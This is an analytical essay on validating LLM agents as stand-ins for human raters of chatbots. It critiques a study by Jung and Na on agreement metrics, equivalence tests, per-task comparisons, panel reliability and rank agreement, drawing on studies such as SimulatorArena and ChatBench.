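Suppose a judge ignores the conversation and gives every chatbot the same score. Its scores have no spread, so its average distance from people depends only on the spread of their scores and how far its score is from their average. If people average 0.77, a judge that always answers 0.60 or always answers 0.94 is about 0.17 from that average, and its HA would be 0.201, matching the human–human difference.

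A judge that always answers 0.77 does better still. Its HA would be about 0.142 if people's average were the same on every task, or about 0.16 if the task averages in Jung and Na's data are taken at face value. Both figures are lower than their agents' 0.188, so by this measure a constant answer would be a better substitute for a human rater than an agent that holds a conversation and keeps a diary.

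The next table applies the same formulas to judges with different spreads. The panel row assumes that the agents' random errors are independent and that averaging their scores cancels these errors out.

| Judge | Standard deviation of its scores | HA with no offset | Offset at which HA reaches 0.201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As variable as a person | 0.178 | 0.201 | 0 |
| One agent | 0.127 | 0.174 | 0.12 |
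| Average of 32 agents | 0.022 | 0.143 | 0.17 |
| Fixed score | 0 | 0.142 | 0.17 |

The steadier the judge, the larger the offset it can have and still pass. The reason is easiest to see with squared gaps, which need no assumption about bell curves. The average squared gap between two people is 2σ_H², where σ_H is the standard deviation of people's scores. Between a person and an agent it is σ_H² + σ_A² + b², where σ_A is the standard deviation of agents' scores. The two are equal when

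b² = σ_H² − σ_A²

A reduction in the agents' variance can therefore compensate for a larger offset. The same is true of Barnhart and colleagues' coefficient, because its numerator adds the squared difference between the two methods' averages to the difference between their variances. They suggest reporting the averages and variances alongside the coefficient so that readers can see which of them produced the result.

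Jung and Na recognize part of this problem. They warn that all their agents may share a bias from the underlying model, such as a preference for long answers, which would shift every score without making the agents disagree. Averaging more agents would not remove such a bias, and the table shows that it would make the bias harder to detect by comparing the agents with people.

### Noisy raters make the test easier

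Careless or inconsistent human raters raise HH faster than HA, because each human–human gap includes two people's variation and each human–agent gap only one's. Suppose the agents' spread stays fixed. If people's standard deviation were 0.10 instead of 0.178, HH would be about 0.113, and the agents would fail to match it even with no offset, because their HA would be about 0.129. If people's standard deviation were 0.25, HH would be about 0.282, and the agents could be 0.20 too generous on every task and still pass.

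Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, demonstrated the effect with simulated essay scores. They gave each of 10,000 responses a known true score, then added random errors to create 200 human raters and 25 scoring systems. The same scores from one system had a correlation of 0.69 with the average of two noisy raters and 0.86 with the average of two consistent ones. The noisy raters' correlation with each other was only 0.40, which was 0.29 below the system's. The consistent raters' correlation was 0.80, only 0.06 below the system's. When Loukina and colleagues tested different systems against different raters, ranking by degradation placed some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones.

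Barnhart and colleagues found a similar effect in a study of blocked neck arteries. Two kinds of magnetic resonance scan looked interchangeable with the standard angiogram when the yardstick was the average variability of all three methods, but both failed when it was the angiogram's variability alone. For the left artery, the variance of repeat readings was about 140 for the angiogram and 577 and 520 for the scans, so including the scans made the yardstick far more lenient.

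A judge can pass clearly and still be unfit for its purpose. In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients*, Campbell, Petrie and colleagues (2025) tested software that estimates the percentage of blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. Two human readings of the same scan differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. The software, working from a handheld scanner, had an IEC of −0.40, meaning its squared difference from the human readings was 20% smaller than the squared difference between the two human readings. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.60 to −0.16, well below the limit of 0.25 the researchers had set. Yet the software identified only 61% of the patients whose hearts the clinic's own reading classed as seriously weak. Some of those misses may have been errors by the clinic, since human readings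 varied so much. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the software would still need to know about the misses, and the IEC does not show them.

Loukina and colleagues propose subtracting human error instead of using it as a yardstick. They estimate the error from responses that two people scored independently, then remove it from the machine's average squared error. The resulting measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), estimates how well the machine predicts a response's true score, the average it would get from an unlimited number of raters. In their simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 for the same system, while an uncorrected measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. Casabianca and colleagues show that an offset lowers PRMSE by the square of its size in standard deviations of the true scores, so even a consistent judge gets a lower PRMSE if its scores are too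 high or too low on average.

The method needs a lot of human scoring. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses with two human scores each. Jung and Na have no conversations with two human scores, because only the person who held each conversation in their human study scored it.

### Separate conversations widen the human gap

Because Jung and Na's raters held separate conversations, HH includes differences in both how well the chatbot helped them and how strictly they marked. Even two people who typed the same words could have received different answers, because the researchers set the chatbot's replies to vary at random.

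Nobody knows how much of the 0.201 comes from differences between conversations and how much from differences in marking standards. If each contributed half the variance, two people scoring the same transcript would differ by only 0.201 / √2 ≈ 0.142. A developer who took 0.201 as the amount people disagree about quality would then overestimate it by about 40%.

The agents also held separate conversations, so the extra variation enters HA as well. If the gaps were squared, equal amounts of this variation would cancel when the researcher subtracts one figure from the other. Jung and Na used absolute gaps, so the variation does not cancel completely, and it makes an offset harder to see. In their data, an offset of 0.10 would raise HA by about 0.018. If conversations accounted for half the variance on both sides, the same offset would raise HA by about 0.025 when everyone scored the same transcripts.

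Scoring the same transcripts would be only a partial solution for agent judges, however. If agents ask easier questions than customers do, the chatbot will perform better for them, and shared transcripts would hide this flaw in the agents.

### When a steadier judge is useful

A defender of agent judges can reply that consistency is an advantage. People's scores vary partly because they get tired, misread questions or take one bad answer personally, and a developer has no reason to want an agent to reproduce variation of that kind.

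This is a good reply when the developer only wants to compare two versions of a chatbot and the agents' offset is the same for both. If agents overrate each version by 0.12, subtracting one average from the other removes the error. Less variable scores then reduce the number of sessions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between versions at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 200 human sessions per version at a standard deviation of 0.178. With agents, whose standard deviation is 0.127, about 101 sessions per version would be enough.

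The saving is real only if agents respond to the improvements that people care about. The fixed-score judge is perfectly steady but would never detect a difference. The offset must also stay constant, which is doubtful if the new version writes longer answers and the agents favor long answers more than customers do. The offset would then grow, and the agents' scores would show an improvement that customers had not noticed.

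Consistency does not help a developer who needs the score itself. A company that releases a chatbot only if its average score is at least 0.79 would have released Jung and Na's system based on the agents' average of 0.80, but not based on the human raters' average of 0.77. More agent sessions would only have made the company more confident in the 0.80.

It also doesn't help when the goal is to measure how much people disagree. A chatbot that works well for most customers and badly for a few will get widely varying scores, with the low ones coming from the customers it fails. On the bell-curve estimates, about 6% of people's scores would fall below 0.5, compared with about 1% of agents'. A developer who relied on the agents would therefore expect far fewer dissatisfied customers than one who used the human scores.

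## What a non-significant difference shows, and what an equivalence test adds

Jung and Na conclude that their agents "produce evaluations indistinguishable from human raters (p = 0.38)". That p-value comes from comparing the human–agent difference with the human–human difference. Even if human disagreement were a perfect standard, a non-significant result would not show that the agents had met it.

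### What a p-value of 0.379 leaves open

Jung and Na's mean difference of −0.013, divided by its standard error of 0.0143, gives t = −0.91. With 15 tasks, t must be beyond ±2.145 to be significant, so the result is unsurprising if the true difference is zero. It would be equally unsurprising if the true difference were −0.026, because the observed mean is halfway between −0.026 and zero.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives two medical examples of why a non-significant difference doesn't show that treatments are equally effective. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments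 were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In the second example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant benefit, but pooling the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

The mistake is still common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

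It also occurs in the evaluation of AI systems. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions by searching a network of stored facts, and compares it with an earlier one, HippoRAG 2. An LLM judge marked the new system correct on 77% of 500 trivia questions, against 80% for HippoRAG 2. On 1,000 questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither difference was significant, so Menschikov and colleagues call the results comparable.

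The true deficit could be much larger than the observed 3 points. Because the observed deficit was not significant, its 95% confidence interval includes zero, and an interval centered on 3 points that includes zero must also extend to at least 6 points. Menschikov and colleagues treat a 7-point deficit on a different set of questions as real and offer reasons for it. For any non-significant difference with a symmetrical interval, the true difference could be twice as large as the observed one.

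Small or noisy studies are the most likely to find no significant difference. Jung and Na's differences have a standard deviation of about 0.055 across tasks, so with 15 tasks the mean has to be about 0.031 from zero to be significant. With five tasks, it would have to be 0.069 from zero, so a researcher could call agents indistinguishable from people even if the agents were 0.06 further from people than people are from each other. Researchers who want that result have a reason to collect less data if they rely on a significance test.

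### The smallest difference the study could detect

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For Jung and Na's comparison, the true difference that gives 80% power is approximately

(2.145 + 0.868) × 0.0143 ≈ 0.043

The value 2.145 is the threshold for significance with 15 tasks, and 80% of values in the same distribution fall below 0.868. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.043 or more, roughly a fifth of the human–human difference. It would detect a true difference of 0.02 only about one time in four.

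*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) shows what is wrong with inferring equivalence from a non-significant result when the test had high power. Drug companies used this reasoning for years to argue that two versions of a drug were equivalent. Here, the flawed argument would be that a true difference as large as 0.05 would probably have given a significant result, so the true difference is probably smaller than 0.05.

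In Schuirmann's example, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if their average blood levels are within 20 units of each other. A small study finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6. The difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the researcher declares the versions equivalent. A more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2. This difference is significant, so the researcher can't declare equivalence, even though the second study gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Schuirmann also found that the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence varied with the study's precision. It could reach 6.0% in a small study and 9.6% in a larger one, while many users believed it was always 5%.

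Jung and Na's data would produce the same absurdity. If they had run about 123 tasks instead of 15 and again found a mean of −0.013, the standard error would have fallen to 0.005 and the p-value to about 0.01. They would have had to report a significant difference between their agents and human raters, even though they would have had far stronger evidence that the difference was tiny.

### Two one-sided tests

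An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is too large, and the researcher needs data good enough to reject that assumption. Schuirmann's version consists of two one-sided tests, usually abbreviated to TOST. Jung and Na ran it as well, which puts their study ahead of many that stop at a non-significant p-value. With an equivalence margin of 0.05, the largest difference they treat as too small to matter, the steps are:

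1. Assume that the true difference is −0.05 or lower, so that agents are at least 0.05 closer to people than people are to each other. The test statistic is (−0.013 + 0.05) / 0.0143 = 2.59.
2. Assume that the true difference is 0.05 or higher, so that agents are at least 0.05 further away. The test statistic is (−0.013 − 0.05) / 0.0143 = −4.41.
3. Compare both with 1.761, the point that leaves a 5% risk on one side with 15 tasks. The first has to be above 1.761 and the second below −1.761.

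Both tests are significant. Equivalence requires this, so researchers report the larger of the two p-values, which here is 0.011. The data therefore support the claim that the true difference is between −0.05 and 0.05. This p-value is much better evidence of equivalence than the p-value of 0.379, and Jung and Na should have cited it in their conclusion instead.

Schuirmann notes that the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. Jung and Na's interval runs from −0.038 to 0.012, so their result passes with a margin of 0.05 and fails with any margin below 0.038. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a stricter 95% interval, which lowers the risk of a false pass from 5% to 2.5%. Jung and Na's 95% interval runs from −0.044 to 0.018, so their result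 still passes with a margin of 0.05.

A study can find a significant difference, equivalence, both or neither. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers tire one group by having them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this does not affect mood. With 15 people in each group, the average mood scores are 0.32 apart and p is 0.42. If half a point is the smallest difference that matters, the study is inconclusive, because the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, which includes zero but extends beyond −0.5. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the difference is significant and the groups are also equivalent, meaning that carrying the boxes affects mood but by less than half a point.

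### How large a margin is reasonable

Schuirmann says that experts in the subject, not the statistician, should choose the margin. The European Medicines Agency's 2005 guideline, which the new draft is meant to replace, requires both clinical and statistical grounds for a margin and offers no rule that fits every case. Lakens adds that researchers should fix the margin before they collect data. Otherwise they can choose one that their results happen to satisfy. Jung and Na's results would pass with a margin of 0.04 and fail with 0.03, and either number would have looked reasonable.

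Jung and Na do not appear to have fixed their equivalence margin in advance, since they report the test at two margins, 0.05 and 0.201. Their abstract calls the agents indistinguishable from human raters without giving a margin, although Lakens recommends stating the margin in any abstract that claims equivalence.

Lakens does offer a fallback that would help to justify 0.05. When neither theory nor practice determines what matters, researchers can use the smallest margin that their resources allow them to test. If the true difference is zero, a study with Jung and Na's precision has an 80% chance of showing equivalence at a margin of about

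(1.761 + 1.345) × 0.0143 ≈ 0.044

so 0.05 is close to the best they could do. A margin chosen this way describes the study's budget, however. Lakens is clear that it does not show smaller differences to be unimportant to everyone. A developer who wanted to use a margin of 0.02 would need about 66 tasks.

The 0.05 margin is also hard to interpret in practice, because it applies to the difference between two averages, the human–agent gap and the human–human gap. Under the bell-curve estimates used for hidden offsets, agents that overrated the chatbot by 0.21 on every task would have an average human–agent gap only 0.05 larger than the human–human one. A developer who reads "equivalent within 0.05" will probably assume that the agents' average score is within 0.05 of people's, which the test does not show.

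Jung and Na's overall averages allow a rough check of that assumption. Agents averaged 0.80 and people 0.77 (p = 0.119). That p-value corresponds to a t of about 1.56, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.03 / 1.56 ≈ 0.019, and its 90% interval runs from about zero to 0.06. These figures are approximate because the averages are rounded, but they suggest that the average scores would fail an equivalence test at the same margin of 0.05.

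The margin of 0.201 is far too wide because it counts human disagreement twice. The test already subtracts the human–human difference, which is 0.201, from the human–agent difference. Using 0.201 again as the margin allows a human–agent difference of up to 0.201 + 0.201 ≈ 0.40.

A judge that picked a random number between 0 and 1 would pass. If a person gives a score of x, the average distance between x and a random number is (x² + (1 − x)²) / 2. For people whose scores average 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.178, this comes to about 0.35. The random judge would be 0.15 further from people than people are from each other, well inside the margin.

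### When agents agree with people too well

Jung and Na's data don't show equivalence within a margin of 0.03, because they can't rule out that agents are 0.03 closer to people than people are to each other. They easily rule out that agents are 0.03 further away. A two-sided test requires ruling out both, since a judge that agrees with people too well also differs from a human rater.

A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new method is worse by more than the margin. The next table gives the results of both tests on the published mean and standard error, with a 5% risk for each one-sided test. Only the results for 0.05 and 0.201 correspond to tests that Jung and Na ran.

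| Margin | t against the lower limit | t against the upper limit | Equivalent | Not inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.201 | 13.15 | −14.97 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 | 2.59 | −4.41 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.04 | 1.89 | −3.71 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.03 | 1.19 | −3.01 | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.49 | −2.31 | No | Yes |
| 0.01 | −0.21 | −1.61 | No | No |

The right test depends on the claim. "Indistinguishable from human raters" is a two-sided claim, and the four unusually consistent LLMs in Han and colleagues' study would contradict it. A developer who only wants to know whether agents can replace people has little reason to reject one for agreeing with people too closely. For that purpose, Jung and Na could have made a stronger claim, because their agents pass a non-inferiority test with a margin as small as 0.013.

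However, the one-sided test would pass the judge that always answers 0.77, while the two-sided test might catch it.

Drug regulators use the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect a difference between treatments if there is one. Poor sensitivity makes treatments look more alike than they are. This makes a false success more likely in an equivalence or non-inferiority trial, but not in a trial meant to show that a new drug is better. The European Medicines Agency warns that doubts about sensitivity can make equivalence and non-inferiority comparisons impossible to interpret. Careless human raters cause the same problem by widening the human–human difference. An equivalence test only partly corrects for this, because it requires a precise estimate but doesn't detect bias towards similarity.

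The agency considers a three-group trial scientifically best, with patients taking the new drug, the established drug or a placebo. If the trial can't show that the established drug beats the placebo, a finding that the two drugs are alike means little. Researchers validating agent judges can include a placebo much more cheaply, and without the ethical problem, by putting constant or random scores through the same comparison. On the estimates above, random scores would pass Jung and Na's comparison at a margin of 0.201 and fail it at 0.05.

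### The 15 tasks one at a time

Jung and Na also compared people's and agents' average scores on each task. Six of the 15 differences were significant before correcting for the number of tests, but only two were afterward. The table lists those six and two other tasks that show how little the remaining results can prove.

| Task | People | People's average | Agents' average | Raw p | Corrected p |
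|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, creative | 4 | 0.73 | 0.91 | <0.001 | 0.005 |
| Health, information | 6 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Software development, how-to | 6 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.020 | 0.300 |
| Business software, troubleshooting | 6 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.024 | 0.360 |
| Business software, information | 10 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.035 | 0.525 |
| Online shopping, how-to | 6 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.039 | 0.585 |
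| Software development, information | 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.068 | 1.000 |
| Education, information | 6 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The Bonferroni correction guards against false positives by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. Without it, 15 independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% chance of producing at least one significant result even if agents and people did not differ on any task. A researcher who wants to claim that agents differ from people on a particular task should therefore apply the correction.

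Jung and Na want to show that agents and people do not differ, so the more serious error for them is missing a real difference. The correction makes this error more likely. If they had run 200 tasks and got the same results on these 15, the correction would have multiplied each p-value by 200, and none of the 15 differences would have remained significant. Agents and people would then have seemed to match on all 15 tasks, although the gaps between them were just as large.

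The uncorrected results suggest real differences. If there were none, the expected number of significant results across the 15 tasks would be 0.75, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 19,000. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that each p-value is accurate, which is doubtful with so few people. Lakens recommends Welch's t-test when groups differ in size, because it does not assume that their scores vary equally. With four people against 32 agents, the choice of test can change the p-value a lot. The six results are better evidence that agents and people differ on some tasks than that they differ on any particular task.

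The six differences also go in both directions. For business software, agents rated the information service 0.14 lower than human raters did and troubleshooting 0.10 higher, so a company that tested only the information service would have found agents too harsh.

On the software development task with three human raters, the averages were 0.60 and 0.81. The 0.21 between them is larger than the average gap between two people, yet the task counts as one of the 13 with no significant difference. Three people can hardly produce any other result. With the spreads estimated earlier, 0.178 for people and 0.127 for agents, the standard error of the difference is

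√(0.178² / 3 + 0.127² / 32) ≈ 0.105

The true difference would have to be about (2.935 + 0.842) × 0.105 ≈ 0.40 for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result after the correction. If an agent rated a mediocre chatbot as excellent, the test would probably not detect the difference. Even on the task with ten people, the true difference would have to be about 0.23 for the same chance.

With samples this small, even a near-perfect match proves little. On the education task in the last row, people and agents both averaged 0.87, and the p-value was 0.990, close to the maximum of 1. But with six people and the same spreads, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.13, so the task would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10.

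To claim that agents match people on every task, a researcher should run an equivalence test on each task and require all of them to pass. This needs no Bonferroni correction. If agents differ from people by more than the margin on even one task, that task has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is also at most 5%. However, the study must be much larger. With a margin of 0.10, each task would need about 48 people to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the true difference were zero. Jung and Na had between three and ten per task, and they acknowledge that more balanced recruitment would strengthen their claims about individual tasks.

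### Scores from the same people and agents

The main t-test treats the 15 tasks as independent, but they aren't fully independent because each of the 43 people did two tasks and the same 32 agents did all of them. A person who rates unusually harshly affects the gaps on both tasks, so the study contains less information than 15 tasks with entirely different raters would.

If the differences on any two tasks have a correlation of r, the true standard error is larger than the calculated one by a factor of

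√((1 + 14r) / (1 − r))

The equivalence test passes at the 0.05 level as long as the standard error is below about 0.037 / 1.761 ≈ 0.021, which is 1.47 times the published figure. A correlation of only about 0.07 would reach that limit. The test also depends on a margin that the researchers could have set lower, so its pass is less secure than the p-value of 0.011 suggests.

The actual correlation may well be smaller. Differences between individual agents account for only 0.3% of the variation in their scores, so reusing the same 32 agents probably adds little correlation. Human raters add correlation only between tasks that share some of the same people. A researcher can account for both sources of correlation with a statistical model that includes each person and each agent, or by repeatedly resampling people with all their sessions instead of individual sessions.

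No such adjustment can show how agents built on a different model would have scored. Running more tasks would show more precisely how Jung and Na's agents perform, but a developer who switches to another model would have to repeat the validation.

### What a non-significant result can and cannot establish

A non-significant difference between agents and people can establish that:

- the data are compatible with a true difference of zero, along with every other value in the confidence interval;
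- a claim that agents and people differ on this measure needs more evidence.

It cannot establish that:

- the true difference is zero, or even smaller than the observed one;
- the difference is too small to matter, which requires a justified margin and an equivalence or non-inferiority test;
- agents and people give the same average score, if the test compared the gaps between scores;
- agents match people on each task, if the test averaged over tasks or had only a few people per task;
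- the study could have detected a bad judge.

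## Whether agents and people agree on what is better and worse

Developers mostly use ratings to choose between versions of a chatbot or to find the tasks it handles worst. For both purposes, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values.

### Small gaps, wrong order

Suppose people and two sets of agents rate three chatbots. One set, the uneven agents, scores the best chatbot too low and the worst too high, while the other, the harsh agents, scores every chatbot 0.15 lower than people do. The last row gives the average gap between one person's score and one agent's, using the spreads estimated earlier from Jung and Na's data. Two people's scores would differ by 0.201 on average.

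| | People | Uneven agents | Harsh agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Chatbot B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Chatbot C | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Human–agent difference | | 0.179 | 0.214 |

The uneven agents' ratings are closer to people's ratings than people's are to each other's, but they reverse people's ranking of the chatbots, so a developer who trusted them would release the worst one. The harsh agents identify the best chatbot, even though their ratings differ from people's by more than people's differ from each other's.

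Rank correlations measure agreement on order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is −1 for the uneven agents and 1 for the harsh ones. Spearman's rho is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. It also runs from −1 to 1.

Some researchers check separately whether simulated users rank systems in the same order as real users and how close their results are. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) compared two user simulators with real users. The better one, an LLM, came within 0.015 of the real users' results on average. It ranked systems with a shared design much as users did, but ranked a more varied set less accurately.

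### Whether people and agents find the same tasks weak

Jung and Na's human participants rated only one system, GPT-5.4, so the study can't show whether agents rank systems as people do. The agents also rated DeepSeek V3.2, but a different model played the agents in those sessions, so any difference between the two systems' scores could come from that change of model.

Across the study's 15 tasks, the correlation between people's average scores and agents' is only 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.66 (this and the calculations below are not in the paper). People gave their three lowest averages to software development information, education learning and software development how-to. Only education learning was also among the agents' lowest three. The agents scored both software development tasks above their own overall average, so a developer who relied on them would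 have looked for problems in other tasks.

However, these human averages are too noisy to convict the agents. The variance of the 15 averages is 0.0069. If people's scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 0.178, the small number of raters would by itself produce a variance of about

0.178² × 0.193 ≈ 0.0061

where 0.193 is the average of 1/n over the tasks and n is the number of people who did each one. That leaves 0.0008 for real differences between tasks. Even a judge that knew exactly what an unlimited number of people would say about each task would be expected to correlate only √(0.0008 / 0.0069) ≈ 0.34 with these averages. There was almost no human ranking for the agents to match.

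The agents' averages have a variance of 0.0091, and noise accounts for only about 0.127² / 32 ≈ 0.0005 of it. Agents therefore separated the tasks much more clearly than people did. The agents may have exaggerated the differences, or there may have been too few people to show them. If people's true averages varied as much as the agents', a human variance as low as 0.0069 would occur roughly one time in 20. This is weak evidence that the agents exaggerated.

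A larger study could settle whether agents and people agree. Each task would need about 15 people for real differences to make up 80% of the variance in people's average scores, if those differences are as large as the agents' scores suggest. It would need about 160 people if the differences are as small as the human scores suggest.

### What a panel's reliability shows

Jung and Na also measured how consistently the agents separated the tasks. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things being rated. For the average score of a panel of k judges, it is

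ICC = V_task / (V_task + V_rest / k)

where V_task is the variance between tasks and V_rest is all the other variance. With GPT-5.4 as the system under test, tasks accounted for 29.0% of the variance in agents' scores and everything else for about 70.9%. One judge therefore has an ICC of 0.29, which counts as poor, and a panel of 32 has 0.290 / (0.290 + 0.709 / 32) ≈ 0.93, which counts as excellent. The same formula gives the published values for panels of four (0.62) and eight (0.77). The improvement comes entirely from averaging, and any raters who agree slightly about the tasks would show it in a large enough group.

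When the agents repeated one task, their two scores had a correlation of 0.003, but the panel's average moved by only 0.03. These results are compatible because repeating a single task shows only whether the same agents stay harsh or generous, not whether they can tell tasks apart. Jung and Na attribute the panel's reliability to personas that lead each agent to examine the system from a different angle. If a persona gave an agent a lasting view of a task, its two scores should have been correlated. With 32 pairs, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.35. But a control panel of 32 identical agents without personas reached the same ICC of 0.93, which also counts against Jung and Na's explanation.

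The ICC therefore shows that one model, asked many times, consistently rates the same tasks as worse, but it can't show that people would agree. Suppose people's true averages on three tasks are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The chatbot's answers get longer from one task to the next, and the model behind the agents rates long answers higher, adding 0, 0.10 and 0.20. The panel's averages become 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The spread is the same, so the ICC doesn't change, but the order is reversed, and a larger panel would produce this wrong order more reliably.

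Using several models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The answers of 100 people per pair supplied the reference. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

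*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Both papers tested judges that read text rather than conversing with a chatbot, but agents that share a model have no obvious reason to make more independent errors.

### Nine assistants rated by people and simulated users

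*SimulatorArena* tested the ranking of systems directly. 107 people held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, 450 about mathematics problems and 459 about documents they wanted to write, and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and a separate GPT-4o judge scored the transcripts. Because the simulated user did not do the scoring, this is not quite a test of agent judges.

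People often disagreed about the same assistant. Among 186 pairs of people who had used the same assistant to write about the same topic, 78.5% gave different ratings and 41.9% differed by more than a point. Among 34 pairs who had worked on the same mathematics problem, the figures were 85.3% and 55.9%. In 35.3% of the mathematics pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't, so some of the disagreement reflects differences in the conversations themselves.

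The simulator matched people's ratings better when it had a profile of the person it was replacing. For mathematics, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. For document writing, it also included their background knowledge, preferences and writing style. With these profiles, rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. These figures come from 27 groups of conversations, with each assistant's conversations grouped by three difficulty levels in mathematics or three document types in writing. The table also gives correlations for single conversations and for whole assistants.

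| Spearman's rho with people's ratings | Mathematics, no profile | Mathematics, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

A developer choosing an assistant needs the figures in the last row. In mathematics, the simulator without a profile did extremely well, scoring 0.97, a score that two swaps between neighbours in a ranking of nine would produce. Nine assistants are too few to show whether the profile made the ranking worse. In document writing, even the simulator with a profile reached only 0.37, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8.

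Part of the explanation is that people rated most of the assistants almost equally. On document conversations, seven of the nine averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, while the two Phi-3 models, small models from Microsoft, averaged 7.45 and 5.92. The ordinary correlation, which depends on the size of the differences, was 0.93, so the simulator did rate the much worse assistants lower. But close ratings don't always prevent agreement. The same seven assistants averaged between 8.20 and 8.53 on the quality of the finished documents, and the rank correlation for that measure was 0.90.

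The profiles may have helped partly by revealing how the person had reacted to the assistant being rated. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the person's real conversation, and the attributes included how the person expressed emotions such as frustration. If an assistant annoyed someone, the profile could describe an irritable user, and the simulated user would then complain about the same assistant. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately created this fault by turning a user's dissatisfaction with one assistant into a permanent trait, and agreement with their reference ranking fell by 0.06. *SimulatorArena* avoids the problem when it ranks 18 assistants, because all 18 face the same set of profiles, but it has no human ratings for those outside the original nine, such as GPT-5.

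It also includes an identification test, in which GPT-4o sees a real conversation and a simulated one and picks the one it thinks is real. It reports only how far GPT-4o's accuracy was from the 50% expected by chance. The mathematics simulator that was hardest to identify, at 5.1 percentage points from chance, correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings over the 27 groups. The simulator that reached 0.77 was 14.5 points from chance, and the document simulator that reached 0.70 was 31.8 points from chance.

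*SimEval-IR* (2026) found a similar mismatch among simulated users of search engines. A simulator that ignored whether results were relevant still produced plausible clicks, but its ranking of the search engines had a tau below 0.21 on every dataset. So testing whether simulated users seem human can't replace testing whether they rank systems correctly.

### Finding the questions users get wrong

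Ratings are unnecessary when a task has a right answer. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The dataset covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations.

When the models answered the questions alone, GPT-4o was ahead by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the models, its lead was nine points if they went straight to the chatbot and five if they first tried the question themselves. A test without users would have ranked the models correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference. A company deciding whether the larger model is worth its higher price needs to know how much better it is.

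Chang and colleagues then tested whether a simulated user could predict which questions people would get wrong. They trained GPT-4o on real conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual per-question accuracy.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
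| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Model answers alone, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |

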